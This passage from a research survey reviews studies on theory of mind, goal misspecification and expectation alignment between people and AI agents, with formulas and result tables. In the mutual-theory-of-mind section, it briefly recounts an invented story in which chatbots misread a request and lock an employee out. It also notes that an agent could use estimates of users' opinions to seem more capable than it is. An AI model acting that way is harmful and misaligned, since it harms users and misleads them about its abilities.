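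To separate coordination from other skills, the researchers first ran each task with all private information revealed to every agent, and kept only the tasks the agents could complete. In the real trials, they recorded whether the team completed the task, then asked each agent about a teammate's knowledge, such as what state the teammate thought the fridge was in.

The seven models did better on the belief questions than on the hard tasks. On single attempts, they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average and completed about 5% of the hard tasks. When all three attempts had to succeed, the rate for belief questions fell to about 16%, and no model completed any of the hard tasks.

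The standard tasks give a different picture. This table shows the single-attempt percentages for four of the models.

| | Standard: task completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: task completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

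On these tasks, both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly. Across all seven models, the two averages were almost identical, at about 19%. The hard tasks were also designed to be difficult. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and 90% of its examples for the hard set were tasks that models had already failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. The results show that a model's accuracy on questions about beliefs is a poor predictor of how well it acts on those beliefs, but they do not show that models always act less successfully than they answer.

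Juneja and colleagues also read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In seven, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part of the job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it found out. The pasta planner avoids this second mistake by mentioning the salt. Other agents wasted messages on a teammate they couldn't reach, or kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

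An agent can have the right belief, try to use it, and still act wrongly. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes vision-language models playing a game where they had to find treasure in one of two boxes. In one failure, a model reasoned about the location in words but went the wrong way because it mixed up directions when turning its belief into movement.

### Noticing from a conversation that two people disagree

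A robot that hears two people talking might notice that they have different beliefs about a place. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested language models on recordings of pairs of people searching a building. A searcher walked through the building while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions over an audio link. For example, the director might think a green box was in room 2 while the searcher thought it was in room 3.

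Three language models read transcripts of six of these conversations, which contained 1,142 utterances. After each utterance, they recorded what each speaker believed, intended and had committed to. Two people did the same from the transcripts alone. The reference record came from people who could also watch the video from the searcher's head camera. A language model then compared each record with the reference and counted the differences.

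Claude Sonnet 4 had about 3,400 discrepancies, o3-mini and Gemma had about 1,250 each, and the people had about 1,600. The people invented far less, recording 233 beliefs or goals that the reference neither confirmed nor contradicted, while the models recorded between 446 and 1,510. But the comparison found more contradictions between the two speakers' beliefs in the people's records than in any model's.

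These counts don't measure how often a model can detect a real disagreement. A model that writes more has more chances to be wrong, and each model judged its own record. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one conversation by hand, 73% to 88% of the discrepancies reported for the models were real, but only 52% of those reported for the people were. The check covered only reported discrepancies, so it doesn't show how many the judges missed. There is better evidence that models working from words alone fill in plausible beliefs without support, especially about where things are.

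A transcript may also contain no sign of the disagreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch, a programming tool. The engineer agrees and studies the modern version, PyTorch, but the lead meant an older one.

The researchers planted hidden disagreements like this in artificial conversations and scored models on a scale that combines how many they found with how many of their suggestions were right. GPT-5.4 scored 32% when asked to list the disagreements. It scored 49.5% when it wrote multiple-choice questions that the two speakers, played by a language model, each answered separately. Different answers to the same question revealed a possible disagreement. When GPT-5.4 could also see the speakers' private thoughts and assumptions, its score rose to 84%. Most of the difficulty therefore came from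 missing information rather than poor reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model to write such questions and tried it on 18 real meetings. It found an average of 2.9 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. If two people agree to put the shopping "in the cupboard", a household robot could use the same method and ask each of them which cupboard they mean.

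## Expectation alignment: goals specified from wrong beliefs about the agent

If someone doesn't know that the salt has been moved, a robot that saw it happen can tell them where it is now. False beliefs about the robot itself are harder to deal with, because people rely on them when they decide what to ask for. Someone who asks a robot for tea imagines what it will do and tells it only as much as she thinks it needs to know. If she is wrong about what it can do, she may get a result she didn't expect.

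*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a robot for tea. She wants good leaves, but the robot takes the nearest ones, which are poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. She had also told the robot to fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and brew them. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow her plan, but the plan is still evidence that she wanted the good leaves.

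### What an unworkable plan reveals about the goal

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a situation by the facts that are true in it, such as "the tea is made with good leaves". The user's stated goal consists of a few such facts, and her real goal may include more. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot could follow a plan that achieves everything she stated but not everything she wants.

The robot finds the missing facts by simulating her plan in her model of the task, where it can climb ladders. At the end of the simulation, the tea has been made with good leaves, the ladder is by the cupboard and the robot has used it. She thought this plan would satisfy her, so these facts must include everything she wants, along with some that she doesn't care about. If the robot can make all of them true in its own way, it does so without asking her anything. Here it can't, because one of them is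 that it used the ladder.

Asking "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't help much. The user would never think to specify that the tea should contain water, because she can't imagine making it any other way. The robot therefore asks about individual facts, starting with those whose answers should do most to settle whether it can satisfy her. Part of this calculation is how likely she is to want each fact, which the robot estimates from the length of her plan:

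P(fact f is part of the goal) ∝ e^(−β × |C(her plan) − C(best plan for the stated goal plus f)|)

Here C is the number of steps, the best plan is the shortest one in her model, and β sets how closely the robot expects her to stick to it. Suppose the quickest way to make tea in her model takes two steps, taking the nearest leaves and brewing them, while her own plan takes five. With β = 1, the relative weights are as follows.

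| Possible extra goal | Shortest plan in her model | Difference from her plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea is made with good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot has used the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is by the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

Wanting good leaves would explain her three extra steps, but so would wanting the robot to use the ladder for its own sake. If she says the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can get the good leaves some other way, perhaps with a long gripper. Water gets a low weight even though she certainly wants it, but this does no harm because the robot tries to achieve every fact it hasn't asked about. For the same reason, it might needlessly carry the ladder to the cupboard and leave it there.

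One question about the ladder would be enough in the tea example, but over ten runs the program asked 4.2 on average and eight at most. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the robot could achieve everything the user expected and asked nothing. In the other 12, it averaged between 2.6 and 29.3 questions, and few people would put up with 29 questions about one task. When the task was stacking blocks, it asked nearly every question it could.

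### The two switches

The tea drinker could have avoided the problem by asking for good leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a case where rewording the instruction wouldn't help. An agent has to press one of two switches and can do nothing afterwards. The right switch leads to a safe end state and the left to an unsafe one. The agent's supervisor wants the safe state but thinks the left switch leads to it.

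She instructs the agent by setting a reward for pressing each switch, which leaves three possibilities:

- The left switch pays more. This looks right to her, but the agent presses it and ends up in the unsafe state.
- The right switch pays more. The agent would reach the safe state, but she rejects this reward because she expects it to have the opposite effect.
- Both pay the same. She rejects this too, because the agent might press either.

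No reward both looks right to her and gets her what she wants, even though the agent can reach the safe state and maximises its reward correctly. The example proves Mechergui and Sreedharan's theorem that a person's model and an agent's model can differ so much that every reward the person would accept fails in practice.

The proof depends on the supervisor being able to reward only actions taken in particular states. The agent takes no action after it reaches an end state, so she can't reward arrival in the safe state itself. If she could, that reward would look right to her and would also work. The theorem therefore shows the risk of specifying goals through actions that people may misunderstand, but it doesn't rule out naming the outcome directly when the agent can recognise it.

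### Inverse reward design and the search for one true reward

An earlier method, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice has a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

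Inverse reward design assumes that Alice has one true reward in mind, and that she wrote down a reward that works well in the environment she was thinking of:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment)

Here β sets how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the one she wrote. Alice's environment had no lava, so she could have written the same reward whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot considers both possibilities and plans for the worse one.

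Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses two squares of lava, a detour takes eight steps, and each step takes 1 off the score. If each square of lava might add −10, 0 or +10, the direct route scores −24 at worst and the detour scores −8, so the robot takes the detour. If it averaged the three values instead, lava would count as 0 and the robot would drive through it.

In simulated grids, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it could not identify lava. It did less well when its reward depended on first classifying each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for one of them. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

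Alice is wrong about where her robot will go, but her true reward still applies when it gets there. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that inverse reward design can't handle the two switches, because it looks for a single reward that suits both the environment the person imagined and the real one. No such reward exists if rewards are assigned only to switch presses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, let rewards depend on features of the whole path, so their method could at least include "reach the safe state" as a candidate for the supervisor's true reward. It still couldn't determine from what she wrote whether she values the safe state or the left switch, because she believes the two go together. Mechergui and Sreedharan resolve this by assuming people care about which states the agent visits, not which actions take it there.

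### When a reward is misspecified

To define a misspecified reward, Mechergui and Sreedharan start with policies and how often they visit each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its occupancy frequency for a state measures how often an agent following it is in that state, with later visits counting for less. They then define three terms:

- The expectation set contains everything the person expects about where the agent will go. Each expectation puts a limit on how often the agent visits some group of states. "Stay out of the nursery" requires a frequency of 0, and "go to the kitchen" requires one above 0.
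- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the agent might choose would meet all her expectations in her own model of the task.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's real model breaks at least one of her expectations there.

A reward of 1 for the left switch and 0 for the right is both human-sufficient and misspecified. The supervisor reasoned correctly from her beliefs, so checking her reasoning would not reveal the error. The agent must find an expectation-aligned policy, which meets her expectations in the real environment, or recognise that it can't find one.

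The user could in principle give the agent her expectation set instead of a reward. But the set might be very long, and she would probably leave out anything she thought impossible. For example, if she believed a robot couldn't jump, she probably wouldn't tell it to stay off the table.

A person can also misspecify a reward even when her beliefs about the task are correct. She may fail to foresee which policy the agent will choose, or misjudge how likely the agent is to reach a bad state. The definitions cover these cases, but Mechergui and Sreedharan do not consider simple mistakes, such as a bug in the code that calculates the reward.

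### How the agent decides what to ask

The agent never sees the expectation set, so it has to infer it from the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm handles expectations about which states the agent must visit and which it must avoid. It assumes that the person plans perfectly within her own model, so she expects the agent to follow one of the best policies in that model and would be satisfied with any of them.

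If any of these policies visits a state, she can't want the agent to avoid it, and if any of them skips a state, she can't require the agent to visit it. The agent therefore lists the states that none of the policies visit as possibly forbidden, and the states that all of them visit as possibly required.

Looking for high and low reward values would be less reliable, because people often reward intermediate steps just to guide the agent, and they may give no reward for something they think is bound to happen.

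Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from the front door to the kitchen. The person rewards it for getting there quickly, and she thinks the route through the hall is shorter than the one through the nursery. The hall and the kitchen are then possibly required, and the nursery is possibly forbidden. If the hall is clear, the robot takes that route without asking her anything.

If boxes block the hall, the robot asks whether it needs to go through the hall and whether it needs to avoid the nursery. The person probably doesn't care about the hall, but there may be a baby asleep in the nursery. If there is, the robot has to report that it can't deliver the parcel in a way she would accept.

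The algorithm builds these lists with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are x(s, a), the frequency with which the agent takes action a in state s. For every state s, they must satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

where start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and T and γ are the dynamics and the discount, as in the Lunar Lander study. The equation balances how often the agent acts in a state against how often it starts or arrives there. The agent first finds V*, the highest total reward possible in the person's model. It then runs two tests on each state:

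1. Keep the total reward at V* and make visits to the state as frequent as possible. If the frequency is still zero, no best policy goes there, and the state is possibly forbidden.
2. Keep the total reward at V* and allow no visits to the state. If there is no solution, every best policy goes there, and the state is possibly required.

A last program uses the agent's real model. It gives each listed state a penalty d, which can't be negative, and makes the sum of the penalties as small as possible, subject to

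visits to a possibly forbidden state = d

visits to a possibly required state + d ≥ ε

where ε is a small positive number. (The published formula has 0 in place of ε, a condition that any policy would meet.) If every penalty is zero, the agent has found a policy that meets every expectation the person might have, so it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks about the states with positive penalties. A "yes" becomes a fixed constraint, and a "no" takes the state off the list. The agent repeats this until it finds a policy or establishes that there isn't one.

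### Results on five grid tasks

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid task, each in four sizes. The person's model was wrong in a different way for each kind of task. The table gives averages for the largest grids, and its last column shows results for a simplified version of inverse reward design.

| Task | Grid | What the person is wrong about | Questions asked | Expectations violated by simplified inverse reward design |
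|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | Whether the robot can use a movable walkway | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | Where the obstacles are | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | Which doors the robot may use | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | Where each type of terrain is | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | Which paths are open | 7.5 | 1.42 |

Across all the sizes, the algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, far fewer than the number of squares. It took between three seconds and just under four minutes. Another query method, designed to limit the worst possible regret, solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes.

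The simplified inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. It gave a high reward to every state that might be required and a negative reward to every state that might be forbidden. It could not ask questions, and it skipped the original method's inference about the true reward. The comparison is good evidence that asking works better than guessing when the agent can't satisfy every possible expectation, but it is not a fair test of the original method.

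Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm is guaranteed never to choose a policy that violates an expectation. The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the person's model exactly, that she plans perfectly within it, and that she answers every question correctly. In the experiments, a program supplied the answers from the true list. If the parcel robot wrongly thinks the person believes the nursery route is shorter, it will conclude that she can't object to the nursery and go in without asking.

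Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest first learning the person's model, with methods like the one that estimated what Lunar Lander players believed about the controls. They also outline a version for people who plan imperfectly, in which the agent must consider every reasonably likely policy, so the same state can be both possibly forbidden and possibly required. The agent would probably have more questions to ask, but they report no tests of this version.

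*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, presents a method that needs only a set of models that the person might have. In their example, a tourist asks the way to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro and thinks every route crosses the river and passes through the city centre. She wants to see the centre but doesn't say so, because she assumes she will pass through it anyway. An agent that knows about the metro may send her under the centre, so she won't see it.

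Tulli and colleagues' method takes each model the person might have and finds its bottlenecks, the states that every route to the goal must pass through. It treats them all as possible unstated goals. If no single route can include them all, the agent first asks about those it can't reach on any route. Tulli and colleagues prove that starting with these questions never raises the expected number of questions. The person still has to answer truthfully and recognise what she wants when the agent asks about it.

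### Whether language models ask about hidden goals

Requests to chatbots can also go wrong when users have wrong expectations about what the chatbot will do. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a customer who asks her bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account, and the bank charges her overdraft fees.

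Sikes and Sreedharan built 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains. In each problem, the person has several goals but has told the robot only some of them, or none, and she is also wrong about the starting situation. They gave a language model both parties' descriptions of the task and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, then asked it to name all her goals. They tested four open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

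None of them asked a question without being told to. But the prompts required a final answer in a set format and allowed no further turn, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave in a conversation.

In a second experiment, three of the models first wrote questions for the person. A fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, played the person and was given her true goals. The three models then used its answers to name the goals. The table shows how often Gemma and Qwen named all of her goals and no others, for one wording of the prompt.

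| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 11% | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 17% | 22% | 20% | 11% |
| Driverlog (deliveries by truck) | 16% | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 13% | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| Satellite (taking images from space) | 1% | 10% | 1% | 11% |

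Questions helped Gemma in every domain but made Qwen worse in two. One reason is that Qwen more often added goals the person didn't have, doing so in 6% of its Rovers answers without questions and 40% with them. With the other prompt wording, questions made Qwen worse in every domain except Blocksworld, which was also the only domain where Gemma improved much. Some runs never finished, so the figures with and without questions cover slightly different sets of problems.

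DeepSeek was also an unrealistic substitute for a person. It sometimes listed every goal, which left nothing to infer. At other times it gave false information, such as that the robot already had the complete list of goals. A real customer may not realise that she needs to say she wants to pay by credit card, and she has no full list to read out. These results are therefore better evidence of how well small models use answers than of how much questions would help real people.

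### Changing the surroundings so that expectations come true

Asking questions only works when someone is there to answer them. *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2026) instead proposes changing the environment beforehand so that what the robot does matches what the person expects.

An earlier version of this work, *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024), gives a greenhouse example. Someone asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering can. She doesn't know that it can also use a hose. The robot sprays the hot lamps, which shatter and set the plants on fire.

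Goal state divergence is the set of facts that differ between the final state the person expected and the one the robot reached. Suppose the person expected watered plants, intact lamps and a used watering can, but the robot left watered plants, a used hose and a fire. Four facts appear in only one of the two states, so the divergence has size 4.

The designer usually doesn't know which plan the person has in mind, so the method calculates two bounds. The upper bound is the largest divergence between any plan that works in the person's model and any plan that works in the robot's, and the lower bound is the smallest. If the upper bound is zero, every plan the robot could choose will end exactly as the person expects.

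An ordinary planning program can find both bounds by writing one long plan that contains the person's plan, then the robot's, then a check of whether the two agree on each fact. If every agreement carries a heavy penalty, the long plan with the lowest total penalty has as many disagreements as possible, which gives the upper bound. Penalizing disagreements instead gives the lower bound. The full method then searches for the smallest set of changes to the starting situation that brings the lower bound to zero and keeps the upper bound within a chosen limit.

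Sikes and colleagues found suitable changes in about 4 to 118 seconds on problems from five standard planning domains. Checking possible changes one by one took 18 to 454 seconds. The experiment measured only speed, because they had built the problems so that five changes would always be enough, and no people took part.

The upper bound also includes plans that nobody would choose. Moving the hose to a far corner would make the robot less likely to use it, but the bound stays the same because the robot could still fetch it. Only removing the hose rules out its use, and the gardener may need it for something else. The divergence is also a simple count, so a fire adds no more to it than a used watering can.

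### Explaining the robot to the person

Removing the hose does not change the gardener's mistaken belief about what her robot can do. Model reconciliation would correct that belief with an explanation, but the usual methods need a full description of what she believes.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* avoids this requirement by letting the person's own questions reveal what she believes. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", she evidently thinks that the robot has seen such a cup. A language model matches her words to the robot's records and looks for the reason it can't do what she asks:

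- The robot doesn't know that kind of object at all.
- It knows the object but hasn't detected one in the current scene.
- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action, but something has to happen first, such as picking up the bottle before pouring from it.

It also checks whether the robot can in fact do what the user asked about, in which case it tells her so.

The user can then correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open the microwave because the microwave is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its record. If the robot hasn't detected the cup, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

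The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained missing objects every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time. Its suggestions for finding an undetected object were right 78% of the time. Many of the errors about unmet conditions came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for the kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92%.

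One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers, and the researchers operated the robot in the live trials. The results therefore show that the explanations were mostly accurate, but not that they help users understand the robot better.

The method also depends on the user noticing a problem and asking about it. In all four kinds of difference it looks for, the user overestimates what the robot can do. The gardener, by contrast, didn't know her robot could use a hose, so she had no reason to ask about it until the robot had turned it on.

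## People who misjudge what the agent knows: three user studies

An agent that waits for questions won't correct a belief like the gardener's in time. The agent has to infer, without being asked, what the person believes about it, which takes second-order theory of mind. People also misjudge what an agent has understood. If they overestimate it, they stop explaining too soon, and if they underestimate it, they keep explaining what the agent already knows.

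### A rule that is easy to state and hard to teach

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that tracks what its teacher thinks it has learned. A person teaches it a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Every card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. The rule uses only one feature and assigns a different value of it to each bin, such as red to bin 1 and blue to bin 2. Green cards can then go in either bin. There are 24 possible rules.

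After each card, the learner comments on the rule. The person tries to end the session when she is certain that the learner knows the rule. If she is wrong, the session continues.

To teach this rule, the teacher has to show the learner green cards in both bins. If she takes the obvious approach and puts only red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, three colour rules still fit, however many cards she places: red and blue, red and green, and green and blue. Only green cards can rule out the last two.

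If the teacher can choose any card, she can eliminate all 23 wrong rules with four cards. For example, she could put one solid red diamond in bin 1 and one solid blue diamond in bin 2, then add a card with two striped green ovals to each bin. The rule doesn't mention green, so a teacher who concentrates on red and blue may think she has finished while the learner still can't tell which rule is correct.

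### A belief that contains another person's beliefs

The learner uses an interactive POMDP, a version of the POMDP for situations with several actors. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) developed it in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005. In an ordinary POMDP, an actor has to treat everyone else as noise. In their example, a contestant listens for a tiger behind one of two doors while someone else may also be opening doors. An ordinary POMDP can include a fixed chance that a door opens, but the contestant never learns anything about the other person's habits.

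In an interactive POMDP, each possible state consists of a state of the world and a model of the other person. The model can include her preferences, abilities and beliefs, and some of those beliefs may be about the first actor. This nesting can go on forever, but then only approximate solutions can be computed, so practical versions stop at a chosen depth.

For the card learner, the state of the world is the rule. Modelling what the teacher believes about the rule would add nothing, because she knows it. The learner instead models what she believes about the learner's own beliefs. The rule stays the same throughout a session, so the update after each card is, in simplified form,

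P(rule, teacher model | card) ∝ P(card | rule, teacher model) × P(rule, teacher model)

The program also updates each teacher model by computing what such a teacher would now expect the learner to have concluded. Planning with an interactive POMDP is even harder than with an ordinary one, so Callaghan and colleagues use theirs only to track beliefs, and they choose the learner's remarks by simpler rules.

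### Two biases and two kinds of remark

Some of the teacher models include biases, such as the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they have in mind. A teacher with this bias expects red cards to teach a rule about red, and overlooks cards that would rule out the alternatives. The program represents this by adjusting the probability of each observation according to how similar the card's features are to the rule's, and a number β sets the strength of the effect.

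Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for whatever fits one's existing beliefs or expectations. Callaghan and colleagues use the same formula for this bias but apply it to how the teacher interprets the learner's remarks. A teacher with this bias expects the learner to talk about red and blue, not diamonds.

The learner detects a bias by comparing the card each model predicted with the card the person placed. Suppose an unbiased teacher would place another red card 20% of the time, and a biased teacher 60% of the time. If both models were equally likely at first, three such cards make the biased model 27 times as likely as the unbiased one, a probability of about 96%.

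By default, the learner makes a confidence statement about whatever it would gain most from resolving, starting with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how certain it is. If the person seems to misjudge what the learner knows, the learner first makes an understanding statement, which tells her what she seems to want it to learn.

Suppose she has used only red and blue cards, and the learner has ruled out every feature except colour. It gives "bin 1 is red" a probability of 67%, because this is true in two of the three remaining rules. It uses a model of her to estimate that she thinks it is 95% sure. The learner multiplies the difference, 0.28, by both probabilities and gets about 0.18. If this exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose by trial, the learner tells her that she seems to want it to know that bin 1 is red, but that bin 1 could still be green. She can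 then rule this out by putting a green card in bin 2.

### One teaching session

Callaghan and colleagues first tried the learner on simulated teachers. In one session, a biased teacher taught that diamonds go in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2. After the first card, the learner was unsure whether the rule was about colour. At the fifth, it said that the teacher seemed to want it to learn a rule about shape, but that colour was still possible. At the seventh, it named fill as the remaining alternative.

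By card 23, the agent had moved on to the bins. It said that the teacher seemed to want diamonds in bin 1, but that squiggles, the third shape, could still belong there. At card 31, it was unsure whether bin 2 was for ovals or squiggles. A teacher can tell from these remarks to put a squiggle in bin 2 next, and then one in bin 1.

A learner with no model of the teacher said at the fifth and seventh cards that it thought the rule was about shape. This was correct, but it gave a biased teacher no reason to change her approach.

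The better remarks did not obviously speed up the simulated teacher. With either learner, the session was still running at card 31, whereas sessions with an unbiased teacher had ended before card 23. The second-order learner identified its teachers well, giving the correct model a final probability of 99% for the biased teacher and 90% for the unbiased one. It also raised a false alarm, telling the unbiased teacher that she seemed to want squiggles in bin 1 when her rule put diamonds there.

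### Thirty human teachers

Thirty-five people then taught the learner in person. The researchers left out three who had misunderstood the task and two whose software had failed, and analysed the other 30. Each participant taught three learners, in varying order:

- The second-order learner worked as described above.
- The matched learner made two confidence statements whenever the second-order model would have added an understanding statement.
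- The random learner made two confidence statements at random moments.

The researchers scored each card by how much information it gave the learner, as a share of what the best possible card would have given. After a single confidence statement, people chose more informative cards with the second-order learner (p < 0.0006) and the matched learner (p < 0.025) than with the random one. All three learners made the same kind of remark, so the improvement came from the timing.

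After double statements, people chose better cards with the second-order learner than with either of the other learners (p < 0.0025 and p < 0.003), so the statements' content helped too. This comparison excludes the random learner's first few turns, when almost any card is informative.

The participants also rated the learners. Only the differences in usefulness were statistically significant.

| Average rating | Second-order | Matched | Random |
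|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the feedback | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Relevance of the feedback | 3.17 | 3.03 | 2.90 |
| Confidence in knowing what the learner knew | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.66 |
| Confidence, after each remark, that it was learning | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Confidence, when trying to stop, that it knew the rule | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.02 |

Better cards did not clearly lead to shorter sessions. People needed fewer cards to finish with the second-order learner than with the matched one (p < 0.044), but the overall comparison of the three learners was not significant (p < 0.082). Session time and deliberation time did not differ.

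Two measures most directly show whether people misjudged what the learner knew. A person who underestimates the learner keeps placing cards after it has learned the rule, and the learners did not differ on this measure. A person who overestimates the learner tries to stop too early, which happened somewhat less often with the second-order learner, but the difference was not significant (p < 0.10). The study is therefore good evidence that the feedback improved teaching, but weak evidence that it corrected people's beliefs about the learner.

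Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to show more. Many participants wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart, so people seem to have taught the second-order learner better without noticing. The study also didn't test a learner that always named its leading guess together with the main alternative, which might have done as well without any model of the teacher.

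### Showing people the agent's guess

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested a simpler form of feedback, in which an agent displays the goals it infers a person might have. The person moves a worker across a grid to one of four numbered stations. The agent controls a fetcher and has to guess the station from the worker's movements and bring the right tool there. The sooner the worker and fetcher meet at the station, the better the score.

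Each time the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. It commits to a station once that station's probability exceeds 0.95. If two equally likely stations remain, one step away from the first raises the second's probability to 1 / 1.05, or about 0.952, and the fetcher sets off. When several stations are tied, it moves in a direction that suits all of them or waits. The worker can therefore save time by choosing, among equally short routes, the one that reveals the goal earliest.

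Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people online and analysed data from 279 of them. One group never saw the fetcher's list of possible goals, another always saw it, and a third could press a button to see it. Everyone played four scenarios three times each.

Seeing the list had no statistically significant effect on the number of steps (F = 0.036, p = 0.965), the time taken (F = 0.075, p = 0.928), satisfaction (F = 2.24, p = 0.11) or self-reported workload (F = 1.455, p = 0.235).

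Amitai and colleagues nonetheless conclude from answers to open-ended questions that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration. Among people who never saw the list, 36% described being confused by the fetcher, while 49% of those who always saw the list described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. But 45% of those with the button found the fetcher inefficient or unresponsive. GPT-4o sorted the answers into themes, and one of the researchers reviewed the result. These answers are much weaker evidence than a difference in satisfaction scores would have been.

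To explain why performance didn't improve, Amitai and colleagues suggest that interpreting the display may have overloaded people at critical moments, but too briefly to affect their average workload ratings. People may also have misread it. A simpler possibility is that they didn't need it. In all three groups, most participants worked out that the fetcher was following the worker's direction. Of those without the display, 40% said they tried to signal their goal early, which was the main way to help the fetcher.

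### Mutual theory of mind

In both experiments, the person and the agent each formed a view of the other, and when either acted on that view, it changed what the other saw. Wang and Goel (2022), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, propose studying the two views together. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) credits them with the idea of mutual theory of mind, in which each party has a theory of the other's mind and revises it in response to the other's feedback.

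Wang and Goel divide this process into three stages. First, the AI forms a view of the user. The user then recognises this view from the AI's behaviour and forms a view of the AI. Finally, the AI can revise its view based on the user's reaction, and should show the user that it has done so.

In one of the invented stories in *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding*, an employee and her company's chatbots misunderstand each other. Kelly asks the personnel chatbot for help with an exception request for a programme abbreviated FML. She thinks she is talking to a single service, but several bots handle her request in turn, each with its own incomplete record of what she wants. One of them misinterprets FML as a kind of leave. Kelly objects, but the bots approve her for disability leave, cut off her computer access and tell her to leave the building.

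Wang and Goel also report two studies of real users. In the first, a virtual teaching assistant answered questions from a class of about 376 students for ten weeks. Every two weeks, the students rated how human-like, intelligent and likeable it seemed. Ratings tended to be lower when the students' questions were wordier, and higher when the questions were more readable, positive and varied. An agent might be able to estimate what people think of it from how they write, though it could also use those estimates to seem more capable than it is. The analysis predicted the ratings of the class as a whole, so it doesn't show that an agent could estimate one student's opinion. Likeability ratings also reveal little about what students think the assistant knows.

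The second study examined the stage at which people recognise the AI's view of them. The researchers interviewed 20 students and surveyed 198, showing some of them deliberately wrong descriptions of their personalities that an AI had supposedly produced. Some interviewees found truth in the false descriptions, and others blamed themselves for the errors. This is a problem for any agent that displays its guesses so that people can correct them, because people may accept a wrong guess. The risk is probably greater when the agent guesses a person's personality than when it guesses which numbered station she is heading for, because she knows exactly where she is going.

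### Theory of mind and messages in a shared kitchen

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested both sides of this process in a cooking game. A person and an agent built on a large language model prepared burgers together in real time. The researchers varied whether the agent had a component for inferring what the person was thinking, and who could send messages: both players, only the agent, only the person or neither. They recruited 80 people and analysed data from 68.

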